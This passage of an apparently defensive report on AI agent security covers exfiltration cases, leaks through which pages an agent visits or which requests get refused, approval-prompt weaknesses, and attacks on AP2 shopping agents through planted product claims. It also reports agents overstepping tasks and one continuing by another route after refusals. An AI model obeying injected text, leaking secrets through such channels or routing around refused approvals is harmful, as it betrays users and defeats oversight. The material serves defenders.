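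OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that many legitimate websites redirect visitors, so checking only the first address can let a trusted site send an agent on to an attacker's site.

EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an outsider obtain an employee's private data by sending one email, without the employee clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack combined two permissions. Copilot could read the employee's emails and files, and the window that displayed its answers could load images through a permitted Microsoft Teams service, which forwarded requests to outside web addresses. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure, and found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's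 changes included removing embedded images and one type of link from incoming outside content.

The destination list also has to apply on the machine that sends the request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it was connected to a user's Gmail. The request carrying the data came from OpenAI's servers, so a destination list on the user's own computer or office network would not have blocked it.

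### Information in the choice of page

A permitted website can leak a secret even if the agent never sends it any private text. The attacker only needs to see which of the site's pages the agent requests, for example because the attacker owns the site. Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A choice among *N* pages conveys up to

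log₂ *N* bits.

If an agent can request any of 1,024 permitted pages, its choice of page conveys 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Sending a 256-bit key therefore takes 26 requests, all to permitted pages and none containing any part of the key.

Limiting how many requests an agent can make also limits how much information can leave, though often only loosely. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) describes an attack that sent one character with each web address ChatGPT opened. For each prompt, ChatGPT opened at most ten addresses, so the attack could take at most ten characters. Stealing a 256-bit key written as 64 characters would have taken seven prompts.

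In July 2026, Willison (2026) reported a leak of this type that Ayush Paul had found in Claude. Claude could read its memories of the user's earlier conversations, and it had a tool for fetching web pages. The tool refused addresses that Claude had made up, but accepted addresses the user had typed, search results, and links on pages it had already fetched. Claude's choice of links on those pages was enough to reveal the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and fixed it by no longer letting the tool follow links on fetched pages.

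ChatGPT had a similar problem. It refused to add data to a web address but could still choose among fixed addresses. According to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*, OpenAI received a report of the flaw in September 2025 and patched it in mid-December.

In January 2026, OpenAI described a rule that lets an agent open a web address automatically only if the company's web crawler has already found that exact address. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address it has found is unlikely to contain a user's secret. For any other address, the agent tries a different site or the user gets a warning.

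Limiting an agent to known addresses makes it much harder to write a secret into a new one, but the agent can still leak information through which known addresses it visits. OpenAI acknowledges this, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. An attacker whose site has 36 indexed pages could assign one to each letter and digit. The post suggests stopping the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session.

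Blocking repeat visits to a page would help against small sites. A site with 36 pages could then convey at most about 140 bits in a session, or 36 bits if the attacker can't tell the order of the visits. The restriction does little against larger sites, since visiting 26 different pages out of 1,024 in a chosen order still conveys about 259 bits.

### What a refusal reveals

An agent that may fetch only one web page can still leak information, because an attacker may notice whether the agent made a request. Dongol analyses a small example called Allow-List, in which an agent summarises an email and may fetch only one web page, a newsletter.

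A monitor that refuses requests to an attacker's address can still leak a secret if the secret determines which request the agent makes. For example, an injection could tell the agent to fetch a newsletter if the secret is 0 and the attacker's page otherwise. The monitor allows the first request and refuses the second, so an attacker who can see whether a request went out learns whether the secret is 0. Two simpler injections reveal nothing this way, because their outcomes are the same whatever the secret is. The monitor always refuses an instruction to send the secret to the attacker's address, and always allows an instruction to fetch the newsletter.

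A refusal therefore counts as one more possible outcome. With *N* permitted pages, each attempt can convey up to

log₂ (*N* + 1) bits.

A single page leaks one bit this way, so an attacker would need 256 attempts to get the key. The monitor can make this much harder by ending the session at the first refusal, because the attacker then learns only how many requests went out before that. Even with 256 attempts allowed, the 257 possible results convey only about 8 bits, as long as the attacker can't also learn something from the timing. However, an honest mistake would end the session too.

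Error messages can leak private information. In another of Dongol's examples, an injected email makes the agent call an internal tool that a private user setting either allows or blocks. The attacker can't see the tool working, but a visible error message reveals the setting. If the message also shows the arguments of the refused call, it can disclose the data that the monitor was protecting. The shop should therefore record the details of a refusal where only its staff can read them, and keep them out of replies to customers.

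A monitor has to cover reading as well as sending, because reading can also leak information. If a secret determines which of two pages an agent fetches from the attacker's server, the attacker can learn one bit of the secret from the server's log.

### Trident's information budgets

The information in each choice can be measured in bits, so software could add up the bits and stop the agent when the total reaches a limit. *Trident* (2026) does this for information travelling the other way, from untrusted text to the model that plans the agent's actions.

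Like CaMeL, Trident has a planner that never reads untrusted text and a second model that reads it but has no tools. Trident adds a third model, which writes the rules for the task using only trusted inputs. A monitor, written in ordinary code, checks everything the three models produce.

The planner finds out about an email by asking questions that have a fixed set of answers. Suppose it asks whether the email contains an invoice and which of three known suppliers sent it. The monitor charges

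log₂ 2 + log₂ 3 ≈ 2.58 bits

to an influence budget, *β*. The charge depends on the number of possible answers and not on which one comes back. The planner can also request a draft reply, which it receives as a sealed reference. It can pass the reference to the email tool if the rules allow, but it can't read the text, so the draft costs nothing.

The planner also learns from whether a question or tool call succeeds. If the outcome could depend on information hidden from the planner, the monitor counts one bit against a feedback budget, *σ*. This is the kind of bit that an attacker learns in Allow-List, but here the planner receives it.

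When either budget is too low for the next step, the monitor doesn't carry out that step. *Trident* gives a machine-checked proof that, if the trusted inputs, the user's decisions and all random choices stay the same, an attacker's text can produce at most

2^(*β* + *σ*)

different sequences of proposals, replies and tool calls. If both budgets are zero, there is only one sequence, and the attacker can't change the plan at all.

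The proof limits how many courses of action the attacker can choose between, but not how harmful any of them is. A single bit can select a harmful action if the rules permit that action. The budgets also don't limit how much private data leaves, because two runs can make the same calls while sending emails with different sealed contents.

The paper tested Trident on ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks, nearly all of which let untrusted content decide part of the plan. It used older models because the newest resist the attacks in such benchmarks. The median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. Even 24 bits in total would allow nearly 17 million sequences, so the proof gives little practical reassurance at these levels.

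To estimate the effect of a cap, the researchers replayed the recorded runs with each budget limited to 32 bits. With GPT-4.1, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 54.2% to 49.0%, and the attack success rate fell from 4.1% to 3.1%. With the other three models, attack success fell from 3.4–4.8% to 0.5–1.8%, but task completion fell by 8 to 15 percentage points. All these attack success rates assume the user approves every request.

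A live agent might do better or worse than the replay suggests. The replay counted every run that went over the cap as a failure, but a planner that can see its remaining budget might ask fewer questions. In the original runs, the researchers set the budgets too high to run out, so the low attack rates came from sealing the text, enforcing the rules and asking the user, not from the budgets.

The researchers also tried setting each cap so that 95% of successful runs without an attack would stay within it. The resulting caps were 39 to 88 bits for influence and 10 to 23 bits for feedback. In the replay, these caps reduced task completion by only 1 to 5 percentage points, but they lowered attack success by just 0.5 to 1.4 points.

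### Choosing how to limit a leak

Trident's designers suggest measuring outgoing information in the same way, with a budget in bits for each recipient, but leave this to future work. In their example, an agent that accepts a meeting invitation reveals to the sender that the user is free at that time. There are three simpler alternatives to an outgoing budget.

| Control | What a redirected agent can still reveal | What the operator gives up |
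|---|---|---|
| Keep the secret out of the agent's reach | Nothing about that secret | Tasks in which the model has to read it |
| Fix the recipients | Anything the agent can read, but only to those recipients | Messages to anyone new |
| Fix the message format | Up to log₂ *N* bits per message, if there are *N* possible messages | Replies in the agent's own words |
| Cap the bits | Any information, up to the cap | Further messages once the cap runs out |

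Keeping secrets out of an agent's reach works best for passwords and keys, because the agent only has to use them and a proxy can hold them for it. When Anthropic offered its web-fetching tool to developers in September 2025, it similarly recommended using the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The shop's agent has to read a customer's order to answer a question about it, so the shop can't hide all order data from the agent. But the shop's own software can address every reply to the verified sender, which stops a stranger's email from getting the agent to send data to a third party. This isn't enough on its own, because the stranger is also a verified sender and could ask for someone else's order.

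A fixed reply format limits how much information an attacker can extract. Suppose the agent chooses one of 32 standard replies, and ordinary software fills in the details of the sender's own order. Each reply then conveys at most 5 bits of information about anything else the agent has read, so leaking a 256-bit key would take 52 replies. A single free-form reply of 500 characters could contain the whole key. The fixed format protects short secrets less well, since a six-digit reset code holds only about 20 bits and could be leaked in four standard replies.

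A cap on bits has the same problem with short secrets. If the shop sends each customer at most three standard replies a day, an attacker with one account can learn 15 bits a day. After the first day, the key still has 2²⁴¹ possible values, far too many to guess, but the reset code has only about 30. Some secrets are only one bit, such as whether an employee has resigned. The cap also has to cover all recipients together, as a spending cap does. If 300 customers each receive one reply a day, ordinary work uses 1,500 bits, and a shared cap that high is enough to leak five complete keys.

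Bit caps are therefore most useful for long random keys, but the shop can more easily keep those keys away from the agent altogether. A cap makes more sense where an agent has to work with a long secret and also answer strangers, and where its answers can follow a fixed format. The support agent doesn't need a cap if each session starts fresh, contains only the sender's own records and can send replies only to that sender. It can then write in its own words, because an injected email can extract only information the customer was already entitled to see.

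## Human approval as a limit

An operator sets argument checks, fences and budgets before the agent starts work. With an approval prompt, a person reads a description of an action the agent is about to take, then allows or refuses it. This works well for catching mistakes, because the agent doesn't try to hide them. If it has confused two customers, its request will usually contain the wrong name, and someone who knows the case can spot it.

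An attacker who redirects the agent can influence everything the person relies on to judge a request. The attacker can choose an action that looks routine, make the request arrive after 50 harmless ones, and have the agent describe the action falsely. Sometimes the attacker can even give the approval. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, cite a security exercise in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the outsider who had requested the reset. Kodathala et al. conclude that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and the approval is tied to the exact action that runs.

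### Approving a tool or approving a call

Dongol analyses that last condition using two versions of one agent. The agent reads an email and sends a reply that Alice has approved. Its memory also holds private data that the plan never sends. In the version called Tool Approval, the monitor records only that Alice has approved sending a message.

1. The attacker's email tells the model to send the private data.
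2. Alice approves her reply, and the monitor records that the agent may send one message.
3. The model obeys the email before the plan sends the reply. The monitor allows the injected message, which uses up the approval.
4. The plan tries to send Alice's reply, and the monitor refuses.

Alice loses her secret and her reply, as in Budget Race, because approving a tool is in effect a budget of one.

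In Call Approval, the monitor records the exact arguments Alice approved. It blocks any injected message with different content and keeps the approval available for her reply. Dongol proves that, for any injection that uses the sending tool, every approved reply eventually goes out and nothing else does, provided the model can't obey injected instructions forever.

An attacker who can measure when Alice's reply is sent can still learn whether it matches the private data. If the two are identical, the monitor allows the injected message, and the reply leaves one step early. This leak is small because it helps only an attacker who can guess the secret and get Alice to approve a message consisting of exactly that guess.

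Many developer tools don't bind approvals this tightly. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software that runs an agent's loop. Of the eight approval mechanisms whose binding they could measure, three passed, one passed in part, and four let someone change the action after it was approved. Making such a change requires access to the paused run or the surrounding code. An attacker who can only write emails doesn't have that access, but a redirected agent with a shell might.

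Even when a person approves an action's exact arguments, its effect may still change if those arguments refer to something that can change. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) examined software deployments that read other files in a code repository. In 296 of 542 commits (recorded sets of changes), the object that a person would approve stayed the same while the files it reads changed. So if the shop's manager approves "pay the refunds in today's list", the approval has to cover the list's contents as well as its name.

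### How people answer prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless, so these rates don't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that they examine a plan more closely than a single command.

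In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the text of one approval prompt changed partway through a coding session to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was making a case for replacing these prompts. The testers also had less to lose than a real developer, because they weren't working on their own projects. Low stakes don't easily explain the decline, though, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

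Independent studies also found that people approve much of what they should question. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. There was no attacker, but 7 of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task. People who were asked about every action approved 40% of the excessive ones. Another group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the excessive actions that the agent asked about. This group saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but that didn't make them stricter. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, such as letting the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone did.

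Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what the approval screen should show. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
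| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped. It is less certain that stating the combined effect did. Its adjusted advantage over the plain log was 7.9 percentage points, with a range from 19.7 points in its favour to 3.8 against. Real approvers would probably do worse than these volunteers, because half the requests the volunteers saw were harmful and they had no chance to get used to harmless ones.

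People also switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. Always clicking "allow" may not mean that a user trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

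The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that a sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use, because the agent doesn't need permission for actions that can't affect anything outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* adds that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more. Interrupting works for a long coding task that has gone off course, but not for a refund, which is complete before anyone can react.

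### Letting a model approve

Claude Code's Auto Mode has a separate model decide routine approvals. The model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read tool results, where an attacker's text would be, or the agent's own explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision. A quick check flags anything doubtful for a slower check that reasons about it. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

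Tests of automated approvers give very different results, partly because some use attacks and others use overreach by an agent that is not under attack. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three products on overreach.

| Approver | Harmful actions tested | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions refused | Tested by |
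|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | 1,000 artificial data thefts | 5.7% | Same 10,000 calls | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | 24 cases of overreach | 54% | 37% | Yang and colleagues |
| Codex | 84 cases of overreach | 93% | 10% | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen Code | 35 cases of overreach | 80% | 31% | Yang and colleagues |

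The high error rates in Yang and colleagues' test were mostly due to missing information. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old files but didn't say that it could delete only the user's own. Of the 143 excessive actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result. Switching to a stronger model didn't reliably help. But when Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the approvers allowed only 8–26% of those 132 actions and refused just 2–3% of legitimate ones. They also gave the rules to the agents, which then proposed no excessive actions in 384 runs. An operator therefore gains more from stating the limits of a job than from using a better approver.

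The evidence on prompt injection is more limited. Yang and colleagues used injection tasks only to count wrongful refusals. No injections succeeded against Auto Mode in the Trajectory Labs tests, but this is probably due more to the models' own resistance than to the approver, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without an approver. Automatic review had a clearer effect for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where it reduced attack success from 19.03% to 5.83%. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so they weren't adapted to either approver.

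In a separate exercise, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Auto Mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

### Building the approval from the call

Kodathala and colleagues built a system called ASU (Agent Step-Up) that keeps the agent away from both the question and the answer.

1. The agent sends its tool call to a gateway on a separate machine. The gateway stores the call and computes a digest, a short code that changes if any value in the call changes.
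2. The gateway writes the approval screen from the stored call and shows it on the user's phone. The agent's explanation sits in a separate box that the gateway labels as untrusted.
3. The user approves, and the phone signs the digest together with a number that works only once.
4. The gateway runs the stored call once. It refuses if the approval has expired or if the agent has since submitted different values.

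The approval screen has to be as strict as the signature. ASU lists every recipient in the title, makes hidden characters visible, and never lets the agent choose a heading. In one test, a user asked an agent to email a report to a manager, and the agent, redirected by an attacker, added a hidden copy to an outside address. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved the request when they read the agent's description, and all refused it when they read the gateway's screen. Across a wider set of attacks, the screen raised the share they caught from 30% to 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material.

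False descriptions succeeded against simulated human approvers 54% of the time without the trusted screen and 3% with it. The simulated approvers compared the screen with the task every time, which people don't do. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers are a better guide to how people behave, and they still approved 43.3% of harmful requests when they could see the exact arguments.

A person asked to approve a tool call may not be able to see the harm in it. In Hossain and colleagues' example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injection makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into the report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool, file name and recipient are all fine. The approval screen therefore also needs to show the user's restriction, word for word, and state that the file contains raw invoice rows, with a link to the step that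 put them there. Software has to trace the rows, because a redirected agent will not report them.

Such detail takes time to read, so it suits a few important decisions. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests telling users in the approval prompt whether they could recover from the action, and requiring stronger confirmation only for actions that are hard to reverse. Applying Malhotra's undo test to the most harmful arguments the tool accepts can identify those actions.

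### One large refund

Suppose the shop's agent may issue refunds of up to $150 itself, and a manager must approve anything larger. The buyer of the $640 coffee machine writes that it leaks and asks for a refund. If a stranger had asked, the argument checks would have rejected the request without involving the manager. Because the sender is the verified buyer, the shop's software creates an approval screen for the manager.

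| What the manager reads | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Refund $640.00, the full price of order 2047 | The stored call and the order record |
| To the card that paid for the order | The payment provider |
| The buyer sent the request | The mail system's check of the sender |
| The warehouse has not received the machine | The warehouse's scans |
| The shop cannot take this money back | The refund policy |
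| Agent's explanation, unverified: the machine leaks | The model |

The manager only has to decide whether to refund the buyer before the machine is returned. The approval covers one order, amount and card, lasts ten minutes and works once. If an injected instruction then makes the agent request $640 for a different account, the gateway rejects the request, and the buyer's refund can still go ahead. If the instruction triggers the approved refund early, the buyer still receives the same amount, and only once.

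Any limit that could be avoided by splitting should apply to a total, so the $150 threshold should apply to the total refunded on each order. Otherwise, five refunds of $128 on one order would not need the manager's approval. If the shop makes 200 refunds a day and 2% exceed the threshold, the manager reviews four requests a day, few enough to read properly.

### The case against relying on approval

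An attacker needs only one approval. Even with the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, people approved 24.2% of harmful requests. If each request had that chance independently, the chance that at least one of ten got through would be

1 − 0.758¹⁰ ≈ 94%.

A person who has just refused a suspicious request may check the next one more carefully, but may also get tired. ASU limits the number of requests, but flooding its simulated human approvers with requests still succeeded 45–60% of the time. Kodathala and colleagues could measure flooding in seven runtimes, and none of them limited it within a run. The shop could block further requests from a sender after the manager's first refusal, but if that refusal was a mistake, an honest customer would be left waiting.

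Refusing a request also doesn't change what the agent is trying to do. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. Some people can't judge what they are approving. Anthropic doesn't expect office workers to evaluate shell commands, so its Cowork product relies on a fixed boundary. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving instructions to Claude Code that included sending out cloud credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. An approval prompt would have been weak protection because the employee already believed the instructions were legitimate.

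The best argument for human approval is that a person may know things that no record contains, such as whether a regular customer's story is plausible. People also rejected 39% of plans, so they do object to some decisions. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But Yan's results show that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough to make people careful. Some of the worst results came from the test most like a rare attack, which placed one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary prompts.

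The shop can use approval without depending on it by setting its limits as if the manager approved every request. If the agent can request 20 refunds of $640 a day, the shop could lose up to $12,800 a day on large refunds, however attentive the manager is. Approved refunds should therefore count towards the shared cap. The manager's judgement then makes a loss less likely, and the cap limits its size even if the manager approves everything.

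## Payment mandates as a worked case

The shop wrote all its own limits and runs the software that enforces them. But when a shopper's agent buys something, the agent's operator, the merchant and the payment companies are usually separate organisations, and the other parties can't inspect the agent. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, sets rules for such purchases. It relies on signed records, called mandates, that the other parties can check.

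AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* states that "all LLMs and Agents MUST be considered potential attackers". The protocol's designers consider prompt injection infeasible to prevent, so they try to limit what an agent can buy if an attacker redirects it.

### Who signs and who checks

The shopping agent finds products and assembles the order. A credential provider, like a digital wallet, holds the user's payment methods, and the merchant's payment processor takes the money. The user gives approval on a "Trusted Surface", a screen that no language model may control. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also requires ordinary code to do all the checking, even at companies that use agents.

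| Record | What it contains | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mandates | The user's limits, and a key identifying the agent | The user | The merchant and the credential provider |
| Checkout | The final items and prices | The merchant | The merchant, when the order comes back |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | Permission to buy that order | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The merchant |
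| Closed Payment Mandate | Permission to pay a stated amount to a stated merchant | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network |

Some researchers call these the intent, cart and payment mandates. In some cases the company that provides the agent signs for the user.

A digest (or hash) of the order, like the one in ASU, links the records. If *c* is the checkout that the merchant signed, both closed mandates contain hash(*c*), so an approval for one order doesn't work for another.

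Open mandates are for users who won't be there when the agent buys. In an example from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, a user allows a payment of up to $200 to a single merchant, and the permission expires after an hour. The agent then signs a payment of $199. The credential provider checks that

payee ∈ allowed payees, and minimum ≤ amount ≤ maximum.

The payment passes. A payment of $201, or one to a different merchant, would fail no matter what the agent had read. The agent can't raise the limit because it doesn't have the user's signing key.

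Two details of AP2 are weaker than the rest. The first is the unit for spending limits. Limits on a single payment are supposed to be in whole cents, but the specification's own example is "100.50", and it gives no unit for budgets that cover repeated payments. A company that read 20,000 cents as 20,000 dollars would raise the limit a hundredfold. The second is the rule against using one open mandate for several purchases at once. AP2 tells the agent to follow this rule, but says only that payment companies "may" refuse the extra purchases. Because the agent may be under an attacker's control, the credential provider should keep a running total and enforce the rule.

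### Three attacks through a product description

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi and Zhu, 2026) showed that prompt injection could affect an AP2 shopping agent in ten trials of one task, buying basketball shoes. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reported much larger tests on AP2's unmodified sample software, with an honest user and 51 fictional accounts. The attacker was a merchant who could write anything in a product description.

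| What the merchant's text led the agent to do | Model | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch another user's payment details | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% |
| Build a cart that didn't match the products on display | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% |
| Choose a more expensive product because of one factual claim | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% |

The rates measure different outcomes. A lookup attack succeeded if the agent received the other user's details, which were labels such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", not full card numbers. A cart attack succeeded if the signed record contained the wrong cart. For product choice, the researchers counted what the agent recommended, whether or not it went on to buy.

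Both models are small and cheap. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is the default in AP2's samples, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is its successor. The older model chose the more expensive product in only 23.3% of trials, considerably less often than the newer one. The researchers also improved the wording of the lookup and cart attacks over three rounds, which raised success from 32% to 90% for lookups and from 14% to 56% for carts. The final rates therefore reflect an attacker who has practised on that model.

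### How much the model matters

The false claim about a product worked on all 17 Google models tested, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. Larger models weren't reliably safer (Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 67.1%). GPT-5.5's rate was 41.1%. Models can evidently learn to distrust such claims, since the rate was 1.2% for Claude Opus 5, which tended to check availability with the merchant or decline to recommend an unfamiliar brand.

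In a separate test of the lookup attack, with 20 trials per model and a generic shopping prompt, the attack's success rate ranged from zero for GLM-5.2 to 100% for Mistral Large 3. Among Google's models, it was 5% for Gemma 4 and 95% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A merchant or wallet therefore can't judge an agent by who made its model, and AP2 has to work with whichever agent the customer uses.

False claims seem to get past training that stops planted instructions. Recent Claude Opus models followed an instruction to favour a product in only 3–4% of 90 scenarios. When the text instead falsely stated that the product had replaced a cheaper one, 27 models from six organisations acted on the claim 71.8% of the time. The two tests used different scenarios and sets of models, so the comparison is rough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in both tests, and it followed the instruction in 7 of 90 scenarios and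 acted on the false claim in 9 of 32.

Louck and colleagues also tried the claim on Google's consumer assistant. The assistant rejected the claim in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat, but followed the same sentence in all 12 trials when it fetched it from a web page. With the sentence removed from the page, the assistant never recommended the more expensive product. There were few trials, but the difference is hard to explain by chance. It matters for shopping agents because they fetch nearly all their product information.

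### Why AP2's checks missed them

The lookup attack happens too early for a mandate to stop it. Before there is a cart, the agent queries the wallet for available payment methods and fills in the user's email address itself. A merchant's text can make the agent fill in someone else's. The support agent's order search has the same flaw. A spending limit doesn't help because the agent isn't spending anything yet.

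After the cart attack, the signed cart contains a price, item or payee that differs from the merchant's listing. AP2 checks that the cart is the one the merchant signed, but not that it matches the listing. A user who is present has to approve the final cart and might spot the change. The tests involved no human shoppers, so they don't measure how often shoppers would notice.

Limits in the mandate could catch some of these carts, but of AP2's two sample shopping agents, the one the researchers attacked, which is for users who are present, doesn't set any. AP2's code library treats an empty list of limits as having no violations. The lack of limits is partly by design, because a user who is present approves a specific cart instead of setting limits in advance. But AP2's security document says that limits keep the worst-case harm from a bad purchase "strictly bounded", and in this sample only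 the user's attention limits that harm.

The other sample agent, for absent users, does restrict the payee and the amount. Louck and colleagues applied its checks to bad carts that 27 models produced.

| Change to the cart | Carts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payment sent to the attacker | 634 | All refused |
| Price raised from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | All refused, with a limit of $349 |
| Extra item added, total unchanged | 597 | All allowed |
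| More expensive product chosen | 567 | Refused under a tight limit, allowed under a generous one |

AP2's limits work well when someone fills them in, at least against the theft of money. They don't cover what is in the box.

These checks don't detect a false claim about stock. The product was on display, the price is correct, the payee is the right merchant and the amount is within the limit. The agent chose the product for a false reason, but the signed records don't contain reasons.

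### What A-VIP blocks

Louck and colleagues propose an addition to AP2 called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection), with a separate control for each attack.

1. **The lookup.** The agent no longer supplies an email address. It sends its session number, and the wallet works out which user is logged in. The wallet returns a token that works once, for one cart and one merchant, and expires within five minutes. The agent can't ask for another user's details because the request has no place to name one.
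2. **The cart.** Software records each product and price when the user sees them. It later accepts the signed cart only if every line matches that record, the quantity is no more than the user asked for, the currency is right and the lines add up to the total. The payee must be the merchant that displayed the product.
3. **The choice.** If the user hasn't set a budget and the cart contains something more expensive than the cheapest product that fits the request, A-VIP asks the user to confirm.

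The lookup control removes the attack by design. Louck and colleagues also had a program check every possible state of a small version with three users, two sessions and three merchants, and it found no way to leak another user's details. A wallet can get most of this benefit more simply by refusing lookups for any account other than the one logged in. The researchers agree that this would stop the leak, though it wouldn't stop a thief from reusing a token elsewhere.

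In the researchers' tests, the cart control rejected all seven types of altered cart. They report no false refusals, which also follows mostly from the design, since an unaltered cart matches its listing. But the check would presumably reject a cart if the shop added a delivery charge at the last step that the user had neither seen nor authorised. The control also depends on an accurate record of what the user saw. The researchers assume that an honest shopping agent makes this record, which is hard to reconcile with AP2's assumption that the agent may be an attacker. Ordinary code outside the model should make the record instead.

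A-VIP can't block the false claim, so it asks the user to approve the purchase. It flagged all 68 carts in which the claim had worked. To measure the inconvenience to users, the researchers also tested 24 honest requests for which the more expensive product was the right one. A-VIP interrupted all 16 that stated no budget and none of the 8 that stated one. It therefore can't distinguish a deceived agent from a user who wants the more expensive product. The protection depends on the user's answer, and people who see many such prompts tend to approve them.

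The controls add about 20 milliseconds of computing time per purchase and don't call a language model. Adopting them will take more work, because wallets and payment processors both have to change their software. Merchants still on the old system would remain open to the lookup attack.

A-VIP also scans product descriptions for suspicious text, as a secondary measure. The scanner wrongly blocked 12% of a deliberately difficult set of 50 honest texts. When two language models rewrote the attacks to avoid detection, 79% of the cart attacks and 17% of the lookup attacks got past the scanner. The other controls don't read the text, so rewording an attack doesn't affect them.

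### Harm within the limit

Louck and colleagues recommend that users state a budget, which they say removes needless prompts without reducing protection. That is hard to reconcile with their own rule, under which A-VIP doesn't ask for confirmation if there is a budget. Let *B* be the budget and *p* the price of the cheapest product that would do. A merchant with a convincing false claim can then raise the price the user pays by up to

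*B* − *p*

without a refusal or a prompt. In AP2's $200 example, if a $120 product would have done, the $199 one costs the user $79 more. The user does get a product for the money, so the real loss may be smaller.

The limit still keeps each user from losing more than they allowed, but it doesn't limit what the merchant gains. If the claim works on 1,000 shoppers, the merchant takes an extra $79,000, and every payment is valid. A cumulative cap on each user's spending wouldn't prevent this either, because each user might buy only once. Zhang and colleagues' survey of blockchain payments lists "misuse under valid authorization" among the unsolved problems of agent payments.

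A-VIP's price rule has other gaps. It does not trigger if the merchant promotes a bad product at the lowest price, or sells an unwanted accessory as part of a single item. The rule also needs a list of the products that fit the request. If the agent draws up that list from the merchants' descriptions, it could leave out a cheaper product because of a false claim that the product is too small.

Users can reduce this harm by naming the exact product or by setting the budget close to the price they expect to pay. Both leave the agent less to decide, though making such decisions is part of why the user wanted an agent. The other remedies are the usual ones for a dishonest seller, such as refunds and expulsion from the marketplace. AP2's records help with these remedies because they prove which merchant sold what, and at what price. They don't preserve the product description that misled the agent,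 so the agent's operator should keep a copy.

### Approving a limit that is too wide

All of this assumes the limit in the mandate is the one the user wanted. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, list 48 threats to AP2 and rate eight as high risk. No complete public AP2 system existed, so they built their own to demonstrate the attacks. In one demonstration, a user wants a camera for no more than $50 and will be away when the agent buys it.

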